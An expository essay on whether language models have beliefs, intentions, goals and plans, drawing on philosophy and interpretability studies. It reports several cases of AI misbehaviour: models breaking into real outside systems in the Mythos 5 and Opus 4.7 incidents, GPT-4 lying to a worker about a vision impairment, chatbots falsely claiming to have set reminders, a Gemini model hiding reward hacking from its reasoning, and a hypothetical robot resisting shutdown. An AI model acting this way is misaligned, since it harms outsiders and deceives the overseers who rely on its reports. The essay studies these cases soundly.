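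An accepted proposition influences output, may appear across many subjects, and has to fit to some degree with other things the system accepts. The system may even represent it as true. So it could meet the conditions for a belief representation about as well as a belief does. The usual probe can't distinguish accepted propositions from beliefs, because its training labels record only whether each sentence is true.

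The distinction gives a plausible third account of Mythos 5's behaviour, besides false belief and indifference. Its instructions described a simulation, and perhaps it accepted this for the purposes of the exercise without believing it. That would explain the gap between what it wrote and what it did. It wouldn't make the behaviour any safer, but it would suggest teaching the model when to stop accepting a premise, rather than giving it more evidence about the network to correct a false belief.

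To tell belief from acceptance, researchers need to change the stakes and the evidence separately. Yamin and colleagues did half of this when they added costs to a problem and found that the stated probabilities moved, which is more like acceptance than belief. Researchers could also read a probe in the same experiment. Friedman and Duede reply that designing suitable data would be a research task in itself, and that such a study would already be the kind they recommend, since it begins from behaviour in varied settings. They also note that on some theories people's beliefs are fragmented, and different situations bring out different ones. If so, changes between settings would not be enough to rule out belief.

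They model this research on the study of weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings with an electric field. Scientists had mapped how the fish respond to signals applied across the whole body. They realised only when they watched fish hunting that these signals mainly resembled communication, and that prey produced much narrower ones. They then applied narrow signals and found a filtering mechanism that the earlier work had missed. As with Othello-GPT, the discovery required both kinds of evidence.

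### What an internal belief adds

We can apply the three tests to belief as an internal state. A state that a probe finds explains something only if it predicts more than the model's own answers do, and more than a description such as "this sentence resembles ones that people usually call true". The general truth direction does fairly well against narrow versions of that description, because it works on topics that were not used to find it. It has been much less useful for predicting what an agent will do. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda could not have labelled the examples for a lie detector without first deciding what the model believed.

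Internal states have a clearer advantage for changing behaviour. Researchers have adjusted a model's activations and reversed a single judgement about an Othello board or a statement of fact, which nobody can do with a person. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that the list of numbers a well-chosen neuron adds could steer a model's behaviour about as well as methods that need special training. But an engineer who wants to correct one stored belief still faces the choice that the Eiffel Tower experiment revealed, between a precise edit that may change only an association and retraining that changes the belief but also a great many weights.

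When people hear that a model has "forgotten" something, they may assume without noticing that nobody can get the information out of it. This is a safe assumption about a person. If Henry has forgotten where the keys are, a burglar who questions him will learn nothing. It is less reliable for models. Developers have tried to make models forget hazardous knowledge by training them until they fail questions about it. Shone and Dunlap examined models trained this way on cybersecurity and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge but leave it in the network. If a developer says that one of these models "no longer knows" how to carry out an attack, the model may indeed fail questions about it, but someone else may still be able to extract the knowledge.

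## Intention, desire and goal

A model that knows how to carry out an attack may have no desire to do so, and people want many things that they never intend to pursue. Everyday talk mixes up several of these ideas. Suppose Priya would like to live by the sea. This is a desire, and she may never act on it. If she saves for years to make it possible, it is also a goal, an outcome she steers her behaviour towards. Once she has decided to move next June, she intends to act later. When June comes and she gives notice on her flat, she acts intentionally, and with the intention of living by the sea. She knows that giving notice will also leave her landlord with an empty flat, but that isn't why she does it.

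Machines can have some of intention, desire and goal without the others. McCarthy's thermostat has the goal that the room should be OK, but it never forms an intention to do something later. With AI agents, "goal" can mean either the instruction in the prompt or the outcome that the agent's behaviour tends towards, and these may differ.

Desire may also require more than steering towards an outcome. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* reports that Cappelen and Dever use Schroeder's account, on which a system desires something if it has enough of eight features. These include being disposed to do what it believes will bring the thing about, taking pleasure in seeming to have it, believing that it is good, noticing information that bears on it, and tending to desire what it needs to survive. A coding agent asked to make some tests pass will work towards that and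 pick out the relevant error messages. Nobody knows whether it takes any pleasure in success, and it doesn't need the tests to pass in order to survive. On this account, it might still desire that they pass, since no single feature is essential.

### Commitment and the software built on it

Much of the research on AI intentions starts from Michael Bratman. *Agents and Philosophy* identifies his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* as the landmark. Bratman held that an intention commits a person in a way that a desire does not. In AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#26 Iwan Williams*, the philosopher Iwan Williams explains this with a chocolate cake. Someone can want to eat the cake and also want to lose weight, but someone who intends to eat it has settled on doing so. It would therefore be odd to intend to meet a friend for lunch and also intend to be out of town all day, although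 one might want both.

Intentions are also fairly stable, since people don't usually reopen a decision without a reason. Intentions shape later decisions too. Someone who intends to go on holiday next summer will have to choose a place and buy tickets, and can rule out anything that clashes with the trip. Philosophers often treat an intention about next summer and the intention that guides a movement now as two kinds of state, though Brozzo disputes this in *Against the Distinction Between Intentions for the Future and Intentions for the Present* (2021).

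Computer scientists soon turned the theory into software. Cohen and Levesque (1990) analysed intention as choice with commitment, and by 1995 Rao and Georgeff were describing belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. A BDI agent keeps separate records of what it takes to be true, which outcomes it could pursue and which plans it has adopted. It updates its beliefs, selects a goal, finds a plan in its library that suits the situation, and adds the plan to its intentions. It then carries out the plan without comparing all its options again at each step.

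A delivery robot that has adopted a plan to take a parcel to room 12 will keep going when a slightly more urgent parcel arrives, but will drop the plan if it learns that room 12 is empty. Its designers have to decide how readily it should reconsider, because it will carry on with pointless errands if it reconsiders too rarely and get little done if it reconsiders too often.

This software passes McDermott's test of renaming the parts. If the list of adopted plans were called G1073, it would still determine what the robot does and limit which plans it adopts next. But the programmer put the list there. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, note that BDI frameworks usually treat intention as basic and don't easily accommodate systems that learn from data. Nobody wrote a list of intentions into a language model, so researchers have to find something in the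 network that plays the same role, or infer intentions from the model's behaviour.

### Five marks of intention inside a network

Williams's preprint *Intention-like representations in language models?* takes the first approach. It uses five marks that philosophers associate with intention, but doesn't claim that they define it. An intention has a directive function, meaning that its function is to change the world to fit it. It can concern a distant outcome, such as retiring in one's sixties, as well as an immediate one, such as clicking one's fingers now. It can be abstract, as when someone intends to get a well-paid job but hasn't yet decided which one. The other two marks are commitment, in Bratman's sense, and a role in planning.

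Williams compared two kinds of internal state with this list. The first is the function vector. If a prompt contains the pairs "rich, poor" and "young, old" and then the word "up", a language model will usually continue with "down". Todd and colleagues found the attention heads (the parallel comparisons within a layer) that contributed most to such a task, averaged each head's output over many examples, and added the averages together. When they inserted this sum, the function vector, into a model processing only the word "common", the model produced "rare".

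The other candidate is the output feature, which, when active, makes particular words more likely in the model's output. Anthropic's researchers found the ones Williams discusses while tracing how Claude writes rhyming couplets. Features for possible rhymes become active before Claude begins the second line.

Both candidates have a directive function in the sense that they cause the behaviour they stand for. Some philosophers require more, because they think a thing's function depends on why it is there, as the heart is there because it pumps blood. In pretraining, a model predicts text that people wrote and generates none of its own. So in a model with no further training, a state's power to drive output might be a side effect of its usefulness for prediction. Training on the model's own output could give the state the history these philosophers require. These states are also sometimes active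 while the model processes a prompt, before it produces any output, and they may then only describe the text so far.

Both candidates do fairly well on distance and abstraction. The antonym vector doesn't specify a particular word, and Friedman and Duede say there is evidence that both kinds of state can concern output at least ten tokens ahead, though human plans can extend years ahead. Output features also show some of the structure of planning, because the need for a rhyme activates suitable words, which then influence the words that lead up to them. The work on function vectors didn't examine whether the vectors constrain one another in this way.

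The case that the model intends a particular rhyme is weakest on commitment, because several candidate rhymes are active at the same time and all of them affect what the model writes. Williams imagines running the model ten times and getting "rabbit" as the last word in seven runs and some other rhyme in the rest. The candidates are more like desires than intentions, just as someone can want to visit both Denmark and Thailand without having booked a trip to either.

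Friedman and Duede object that people keep alternatives open too. A sensible planner often has a Plan B, and having one affects how they go about Plan A. Someone might pick a restaurant partly because there is another next door. They are right that a backup can influence the main plan, but people normally turn to Plan B because something has gone wrong with Plan A. In some runs, the model ends on a different rhyme although nothing has gone wrong with the first one. Perhaps the commitment comes later, when the model writes a word, since the word is then in the context and whatever follows has to fit it.

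### If the outcome were guaranteed anyway

The definition by Ward and colleagues needs no access to the network. It concerns the intention with which an agent acts, as when Alice waters her plants with the intention of making them grow. Roughly, an agent that chose action $a$ intended outcome $o$ if some other action $a'$ would have been just as good for it, had someone guaranteed that $a'$ would also bring about $o$. If $U$ is how good the result is for the agent, the condition is

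$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid a',\ o \text{ guaranteed}]$$

In one of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose, for illustration, that the insurance pays 10,000 and Bob loses 3,000 worth of tools, so the fire leaves him 7,000 better off than leaving the garage alone. If the insurer were certain to pay anyway, he would prefer to leave the garage alone and get the full 10,000, so he intended to collect the insurance. If Alice's car were certain to burn anyway, he would still prefer the fire, because leaving the garage alone would still get him nothing. So he didn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knew that he would.

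The full definition also covers actions with several reasons. Suppose giving to charity costs Alice 5 and brings her three benefits worth 4 each: she helps people, looks generous and pays less tax. Giving leaves her 7 better off. If she kept her money, one guaranteed benefit would leave her only 4 better off, but any two would leave her 8 better off. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest sets of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would remove her reason to give. Any two of the benefits form such a set, so she intends all three. She doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter, which she doesn't care about, because it belongs to no such set.

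Agents also intend the means to their ends. A robot that fetches coffee may have to get beans, work the machine and stop anyone from switching it off before it finishes. It intends each of these steps because it could skip any step that was guaranteed to happen anyway. The robot could therefore intend to resist shutdown without wanting to stay on for its own sake.

An agent's intentions depend on its beliefs. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He got the outcome he wanted, but he didn't intend to bring it about that way. Since an AI system's beliefs are hard to establish, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test for intention, in which an observer fixes an outcome and sees whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that this test agrees with their belief-based one if the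 agent would act optimally after any such intervention and switches only if it strictly gains.

They apply this to CoinRun, a video game in which the player crosses a level to reach a coin. Other researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the far right, so it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course when the coin was moved, so it had intended to get the coin. Someone who watched only the original levels would have attributed the same intention to both agents.

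The researchers tested GPT-4 by changing the prompt. When a user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help at once. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it gave advice about aspirin instead. Under the test, this change implies that GPT-4 intended its first reply to get an ambulance to the user. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) builds larger tests from the same definition and reports that language models can show consistent intentions.

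Another case shows how the method can go wrong. GPT-4 translated a French text on making an explosive into English. When the user added that they already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence drew attention to what the text was. Telling a model that an outcome has already happened also gives it other information, and the test works only if that other information doesn't cause the change in behaviour.

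### Goals in a grid world

An agent that misses its target may lack the goal, lack the skill, or be mistaken about where the target is. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate these explanations. They had OpenAI's model GPT-OSS-20B move through square grids towards a target, one step at a time, with the whole grid described in its prompt. They ran it ten times on each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from fully open to maze-like.

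As the grids got larger and harder, the agent's share of correct moves fell from about 97% to 79%. But rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, didn't significantly change its performance. This supports the claim that the agent was heading for the goal rather than following a habit such as moving right.

They then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of games described in its training text. The goal in the prompt explains most of the agent's behaviour, but not why it moved towards a useless key.

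To find out whether the agent's mistakes came from misrepresenting the grid, the researchers trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The better probe identified about 70% of squares correctly and placed the agent and the goal, on average, within two squares of their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. The agent may therefore often have pursued the goal sensibly, but with a slightly wrong idea of where things were.

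This evidence is weaker than it looks. There are only four possible moves, so some of the matches must be luck, and overall the real grid predicted the agent's moves better than the reconstructed one did. The reconstructed grid predicted better than the real one when the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the agent and the goal, but this presumably also let more moves count as correct. Altering the activations changed the agent's choices only when the researchers edited every layer at once, so it is still unclear whether the map they decoded is the one that guides the agent.

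### Promises that nothing can keep

The grid-world agent needed its goal only until the run ended, but a chatbot that writes "I'll remind you tomorrow" commits itself to something after its turn is over, when it may not be running. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines an empty commitment as a promise of later action that nothing in the system's tools or software could carry out. Whether a promise is empty depends only on how the system is set up when it makes the promise, so one can check without waiting to see whether the action happens.

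Researchers wrote or collected 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning", and gave them to four small models with freely available weights. Some versions had no tools, while others had a scheduler, a memory store or a way to pass work to human staff. With no tools and no information about when they would run, the models failed in 45.9% of their replies. Most of these failures were empty promises, but in 8.7% of replies the model claimed to have already done something, such as setting a reminder. An automatic checker classified the replies, and it sometimes mistook an honest refusal for a promise. After correcting for this, the researchers put the failure rate at no less than 31.5%.

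These models may have been sincere but had false beliefs about themselves, like a person who promises to phone tomorrow without knowing that the lines will be down. The results partly support this. Failures fell to 25.0% when the researchers added a few sentences stating that the model ran only when the user wrote and couldn't act between messages.

False belief explains less once the model has a scheduler. Someone who intends to give a reminder at nine, and has an alarm clock, sets the alarm. Leaving aside replies that mainly asked for details, the models failed to call the necessary tool for 7.6% of the promises that required one. Telling them about their situation made no detectable difference to this rate. Instructing them to call the tool or decline didn't help either, and made them refuse more requests they could have met. In these cases the model made a promise but didn't take the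 ordinary next step, which is a better reason to doubt that it had an intention.

The behaviour is much rarer in a more capable model. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of replies without tools, mostly because it said what it couldn't do, and never falsely claimed to have acted. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-6.1 Sol was also the judge.

### Meaning and newly coined names

Some philosophers would deny that the chatbot promised anything. They would argue, against Cappelen and Dever, that words have literal meaning only if suitable intentions lie behind them, and that language models have none. Lederman and Mahowald agree that meaning has to start with agents who have beliefs, desires and intentions, but they distinguish this basic meaning from derivative meaning. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a photocopier, his name on the copy still refers to him, although nobody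 intended to make a copy.

Derivative meaning can extend to new sentences. A program might take "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replace the name with another at random. "Plato was born in 1564" is false but meaningful, because the program preserves the structure of a sentence that a person wrote. Lederman and Mahowald judge that even the Shakespeare sentence would mean nothing if a program produced it by picking every word at random. Language models are more like the name-swapping program, because their output reliably keeps the features that made their training text intelligible. If this is right, their output could be meaningful even if they have no intentions.

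Models invent names for parts of their own drawings, a puzzle that led Lederman and Mahowald to suggest that models may have intentions of their own. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* instead attributes the intention to the programmers, who designed the system to answer questions with true sentences. That reply has some force, since a computer that issues registration numbers can give a car a number nobody has thought of, and the number refers to that car because people set the system up for this purpose. But the registration computer has a fixed rule for matching numbers to cars, whereas the programmers of a chatbot gave it no rule for naming parts of drawings. The invented names are therefore some evidence that models have intentions, though only for someone who already accepts that good explanations of behaviour settle what a system intends.

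Intention is easily confused with "intentionality", the philosophical term for the way a thought or sentence is about something. A road sign, for example, can be about the next town without having any intentions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* discusses Grindrod's view that a model's words have intentionality because the model produces them using a mapping between its internal states and the world. The paper replies that this leaves open whether the model does anything intentionally.

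The same dispute arises over art, where most philosophers deny that current models can author artworks, often because they think authorship requires intentions. *Artificial Artists and their Intentions*, which PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page summarises, distinguishes three kinds of intention that authorship might require and argues that some models may have all three.

### Intent in judging what a model did

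We judge people differently depending on whether they meant to cause harm, and some words for bad conduct apply only to intentional acts. Deceiving someone, in the ordinary sense, involves intending to mislead them. Ward and colleagues point out that some researchers have defined lying for language models without mentioning intent, because intention "is not clearly defined for LLMs". Such a definition is easier to apply, but readers who are told that a model lied will probably still assume it meant to mislead.

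*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) discusses an early case from OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-4. The model asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and the worker jokingly asked if it was a robot. The testers had prompted GPT-4 to write out its reasoning, and there it wrote that it should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The reasoning describes an intention to deceive, and GPT-4 acted on it in its reply, though the testers had given it the goal it was pursuing.

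Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, warn against relying on cases like this. They compare research on AI scheming, in which a model would secretly pursue goals its developers didn't want, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. In their view, the ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes, attributed human traits too readily and had no strong theory of what they were testing, and work on scheming risks the same mistakes. Some models may still scheme, but one striking transcript should lead to a controlled test. For GPT-4, the obvious test would be to rerun the exchange with a worker who had already agreed to solve the puzzle no matter who was asking, and see whether GPT-4 still made the excuse.

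Anthropic's September 2026 assessment did include experiments of this kind. It covers the Mythos 5 upload and three other incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. How bad the incidents were depends heavily on whether the models believed the systems were real, since someone who damages what they believe is a practice target doesn't intend to harm anyone. Even a model that knew the systems were real may not have intended the harm in Ward's sense. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, so the harm to outsiders was more like a side effect, as with Alice's car, than a goal, as with the insurance money.

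Anthropic's charge of recklessness fits this better than a charge of malice would. Recklessness requires some awareness of the risk, but not an aim to cause harm. Several findings suggest that Mythos 5 had this awareness. Separate instances of the model were much more likely to take pieces of evidence from the incident as signs of a real system when the researchers showed them each piece alone, without the preceding context. During the incident, the model sometimes responded to such signs by remarking that its planned next step would work on a real network as well as on a fake one. When questioned afterwards, it was more likely to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answer. Its activations also provided weak evidence of this awareness.

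Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour needs a different explanation, because the model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. Its belief about permission affected what it did much as a person's would, although it had hardly questioned that belief on its own.

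Anthropic also built simulated tests from parts of these incidents and of one involving OpenAI's models and the company Hugging Face. In the test based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so it is hard to know what they would have done to a real target.

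### What an intention predicts and what people infer from it

An explanation that cites a goal or intention should predict new behaviour better than a good description that doesn't. In the grid world, the goal explanation predicted that rotating the grid would make no difference, which a list of habitual moves would not have predicted. It didn't predict the detours towards a useless key, which an association learned in training explains better. In CoinRun, "it runs to the right" and "it wants the coin" predicted the same moves in every original level, and only a level where their predictions differed showed which was correct.

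If an AI system acts on an intention, removing its reason for the act should stop the act. The test by Ward and colleagues is based on this idea, so an engineer can already use an intention that passes it to change the behaviour. Inside the network, researchers can switch on a simple task with function vectors, but nobody has found a state they can edit to cancel an agent's longer-term goal. For false promises, Tang and colleagues got the best results by having the model rewrite any reply that their checker flagged. This cut failures without tools by 42.5 percentage points, but it changes what the model says without giving it the missing intention.

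When an AI model says "I will", people often infer things that aren't true of it. If a colleague says she will remind us at nine, we assume that she has made a note of it, will turn down anything that clashes, and will tell us if she can't do it. A chatbot without a scheduler that says the same thing won't be running at nine the next morning, so it can't send the reminder or an apology.

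## Plans: written, computed and followed

An agent that writes "I'll read the settings file, fix the bug and run the tests" has stated a plan. Tang and colleagues don't count such announcements as commitments, because the agent hasn't promised anything that lasts beyond its turn. Bratman held that people's intentions are usually parts of larger plans, and human planning tends to involve several activities. Someone giving a dinner works out the order of the steps, perhaps writes a list, and chooses the starter with the dessert already in mind. In AI research, "plan" can mean a sequence of actions that a program finds by searching, a text that a model writes before it acts, or an internal representation of later output that shapes earlier output.

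A system can have any one of these kinds of plan without the others. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) includes the task of completing "Someone who handles financial records is" with an article and a noun. A search program could try every article with every noun in a dictionary, keep the combination that is grammatical and true, and store the two words in separate lists. When it later looks up the first word and prints "an", it need not have anything about accountants active. A chatbot could write "I'll pick the noun first and then an article to match" and still produce "a accountant" if that sentence had no effect on its choice. A language model could produce "an" because something inside it already stands for "accountant", without writing a plan or trying alternatives.

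### Plans found by search

In classical AI, a planning problem consists of a starting situation, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has conditions that must hold before it and effects that hold after it, and a planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. In Blocksworld, the standard exercise, a robot hand moves one block at a time. Suppose block C sits on block A, block B stands beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A program that works first on getting A onto B puts C on the table and A on B, but then has to take A off again to move B onto C. A program that searches whole sequences finds the three moves needed: C to the table, B onto C, then A onto B.

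The claim that language models can't plan comes largely from tests such as PlanBench, a benchmark built by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues. In 2023, GPT-4 solved about a third of its Blocksworld problems, but hardly any once the researchers gave the actions unrelated names. Names make no difference to a search program, so the researchers concluded that the model was mostly recalling similar text. They recommended having language models suggest plans and a separate program check them.

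The scores soon rose. In 2024 the same group found that OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length in writing before it answers, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. A year later Augusto Corrêa and colleagues gave GPT-5 problems from a planning competition, and it solved about as many as LAMA, an established search-based planner. Disguising the names still lowered the language models' scores, though less than it had with earlier models. By then language models could produce valid plans. In 2026 even GPT-OSS-20B, the small model that moved through grids towards a target, usually chose a correct move on the hardest grids.

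It is harder to tell whether the models find these plans by searching. A model may search in its written output, writing out a sequence, detecting that it fails and trying another. It may also have learned what solutions to such problems look like. Either could produce a valid plan, and the lower scores on disguised problems suggest that familiar words still help. LAMA builds its plans from the stated rules, so they are correct by construction, but a language model's plans need checking.

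### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best evidence for the internal kind of plan comes from the rhyming couplets that Williams discusses in connection with intention. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only near the end of the line.

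They first traced which features had contributed to the word "rabbit". Some of the important ones were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for words with that sound, including "rabbit" and "habit".

The researchers then altered these features and let Claude write the line again. When they suppressed "rabbit", the new line ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", which they had found in a different poem, Claude wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The same change had an effect only when made at the line break.

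The team also looked at the word "like" in the middle of the line to see whether the early choice of rhyme shaped the rest of the line, as a plan would. The "rabbit" features had promoted features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable. When the team suppressed "rabbit", Claude changed the wording to lead up to "habit". They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", which Claude continued, without any injection, with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

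A feature active at the line break can influence words written much later because attention lets each new position draw on what the network computed at earlier ones. According to Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the prediction at the 101st token in Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 attention links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. A planned word can therefore affect the whole line even though it appears only at the end.

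The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. Claude may not have planned the others, or the method may have missed the features, since it captures only part of what the network computes. The evidence also covers only one line of verse at a time.

### Planning and its lookalike in smaller models

Many earlier studies had claimed to find planning on weaker grounds. They trained a probe to predict a model's later words from its current activations, and treated success as a sign of a plan. But Hanna and Ameisen point out that if a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of its later numbers, though the model has nothing to plan. In ordinary text, whatever the network computes to choose the next word may also happen to be useful for a later one. In 2024 Wilson Wu and two colleagues called this the breadcrumbs hypothesis.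 They contrasted it with the idea that a model does extra work now because it will need the result later, and found that the breadcrumbs hypothesis explained most of what they saw in small language models.

Hanna and Ameisen define planning by two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word or concept causes the model to produce that word or concept. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for it. For example, a model writing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". That would satisfy the first condition but probably not the second, because a model can predict "is" without knowing which city comes next.

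Hanna and Ameisen used a published test to show how much the definition excludes. Given the first sentence of a children's story, a model had to write a next sentence that introduced a new animal. For some models, a probe could predict fairly well from the activations at the end of the prompt which animal would appear. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced those activations with ones from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the activations had contained a plan, that different animal should have appeared, but it did in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested, and usually the animal didn't change. The sentences also didn't prepare for a particular animal. One described "a small, curious fox", but many other animals would fit that description.

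The task about financial records gave a more positive result. Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. The two smallest always wrote "a". The largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, and the models in between improved steadily with size. The smaller models could often predict the coming word but failed to choose the preceding word to fit it. In a similar task about how many animals were left, they produced phrases such as "there are 1 dog", with the right number after the wrong verb.

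Features for "accountant" were active in the largest model before it wrote the article, and they activated other features that promoted "an". When the researchers switched off such features for the planned word, "an" became less likely. When they multiplied them by five in cases where a model had failed, "an" became much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights, but boosting random features didn't help. Switching off or boosting the planned word's features made little difference where the right answer was "a", which the models write by default.

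The "accountant" features seem to raise the probability of "an" largely through a further step that selects the article, rather than directly. When Hanna and Ameisen held all the model's other features fixed, so that only the direct route remained, the effects became much weaker. The result doesn't extend to Spanish, where the noun determines whether "el" or "la" comes before it. Even large models often missed "la", and altering the corresponding features did little.

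Rhyming couplets were harder still. The larger models rhymed more than half the time, but mostly without preparing the line for the rhyme. Near the end of the second line, features that mark the approaching line break made the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. When the researchers suppressed the features for that sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different sound, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so they met the first condition.

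The words before the rhyme also changed, but that alone doesn't show that they prepared for it. To test this second condition, the researchers removed the last word from the lines the models had written under this influence. If the models had been preparing for the new rhyme, these unfinished lines should have made it easier for them to produce that rhyme than the original lines did, but they made no difference. Some results hinted at planning over shorter distances. For example, a feature for "night" led a model to write "in the night". But even in the largest model, only about 10% of attempts to steer with such features produced a coherent text that contained the word and prepared for it.

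Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning backwards is hard to learn and that pretraining does little to encourage it. A model in pretraining always receives the correct earlier words, so even if it would have chosen "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an". Models that later train on their own output must continue from any poor choices they make, so this training may encourage planning more. This could partly explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku showed more planning than the Qwen-3 models, but the two studies differed in too many ways to be sure.

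### Whether written reasoning drives the action

A written plan or chain of thought is much easier to read than a feature, but its connection with what the model does is less clear. The text may produce the answer, or it may only accompany it. Anthropic found examples of both in Claude. When Claude wrote out its working for the square root of 0.64, its activations contained the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When it had to give the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. If the prompt hinted at an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from it to find steps that would lead there. When Claude added 36 and 59, one path through the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, but when asked how it had done the sum, Claude described carrying the one.

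Kambhampati and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, that we shouldn't call the text a model produces before its answer "thinking". Developers typically train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, so the text before the answer need not mean what a reader takes it to mean. The group also trained small models to find paths through mazes, using examples that included the steps of a search algorithm. The trained models often reached a correct path through invalid steps. Models trained on steps from unrelated mazes did about as well, and sometimes better on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Intermediate text can therefore improve an answer even when its apparent content is irrelevant. Kambhampati and colleagues worry that users who think of this text as reasoning will trust an answer because the working looks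 sound.

The maze experiments show that this can happen, but not how often. The models were small and had learned only a formal notation for one sort of problem. Writing down real intermediate results is useful to a large model, because each forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers and a longer calculation has to store its results somewhere. In a small experiment reported in *Intention Collapse* (Vera, 2026), a Mistral model solved 5.5% of 200 school mathematics problems when it answered directly and 53% when it reasoned in writing first. Smolin and Wilder likewise found that much of the variation in a model's stated probability depended on which piece of reasoning came before it. Kambhampati could accept both results, because they show that the text affects the output but not that its meaning does. The square root example is better evidence for the opposing view, because the written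 step matched an internal one.

Google found further evidence by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not used for any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also fell on the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to score well without really doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related words, fell by 61%. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as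 often as before.

If shortcuts as a whole increased by the same 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, including 11 unmentioned, there were about 126 at the end, including 46 unmentioned. So the penalty changed what the model wrote but evidently didn't stop it from taking shortcuts, and the model often didn't need to write about a shortcut to take one. This supports Kambhampati's warning. But before the penalty took effect, the model had mentioned almost nine in ten of its shortcuts, so anyone who read its reasoning then would have learned a good deal about what it was doing. Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

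### What agents do with the plans they state

In everyday use, the written plan is often a to-do list or a few sentences about what the agent will do next. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such plans with the recorded actions of coding agents working for real developers. Of the 5,851 sessions in the public dataset they used, 2,646 contained both a plan and a log of actions. They sorted planned steps and actions into six types, such as reading files, writing files and running commands. They then measured how far the log $L$ departed from the plan $P$:

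$$\text{divergence} = 1 - \frac{\text{LCS}(P, L)}{|P|}$$

Here $|P|$ is the number of planned steps, and LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in the same order in both the plan and the log, with gaps allowed. Suppose an agent plans to read, write and then run something, but its log shows read, run, write. The longest such series has two steps, so the divergence is 1/3. Divergence averaged 0.357 across the sessions, and agents never carried out 27.7% of their stated steps.

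These figures are rough. The researchers compared only types of action, so an agent that planned to edit one file and edited another counts as having followed its plan, and agents may have departed from their plans more often than the figures show. But a language model extracted the steps, and a hand check found that 19% of them weren't intentions the agent had stated, which could make agents look less faithful than they were. An agent also may not have a single plan to measure against. When an agent had both written a to-do list and described its next steps in prose, the two overlapped little, because the list tended to break down the user's request and the prose tended to deal with the code the agent had just read.

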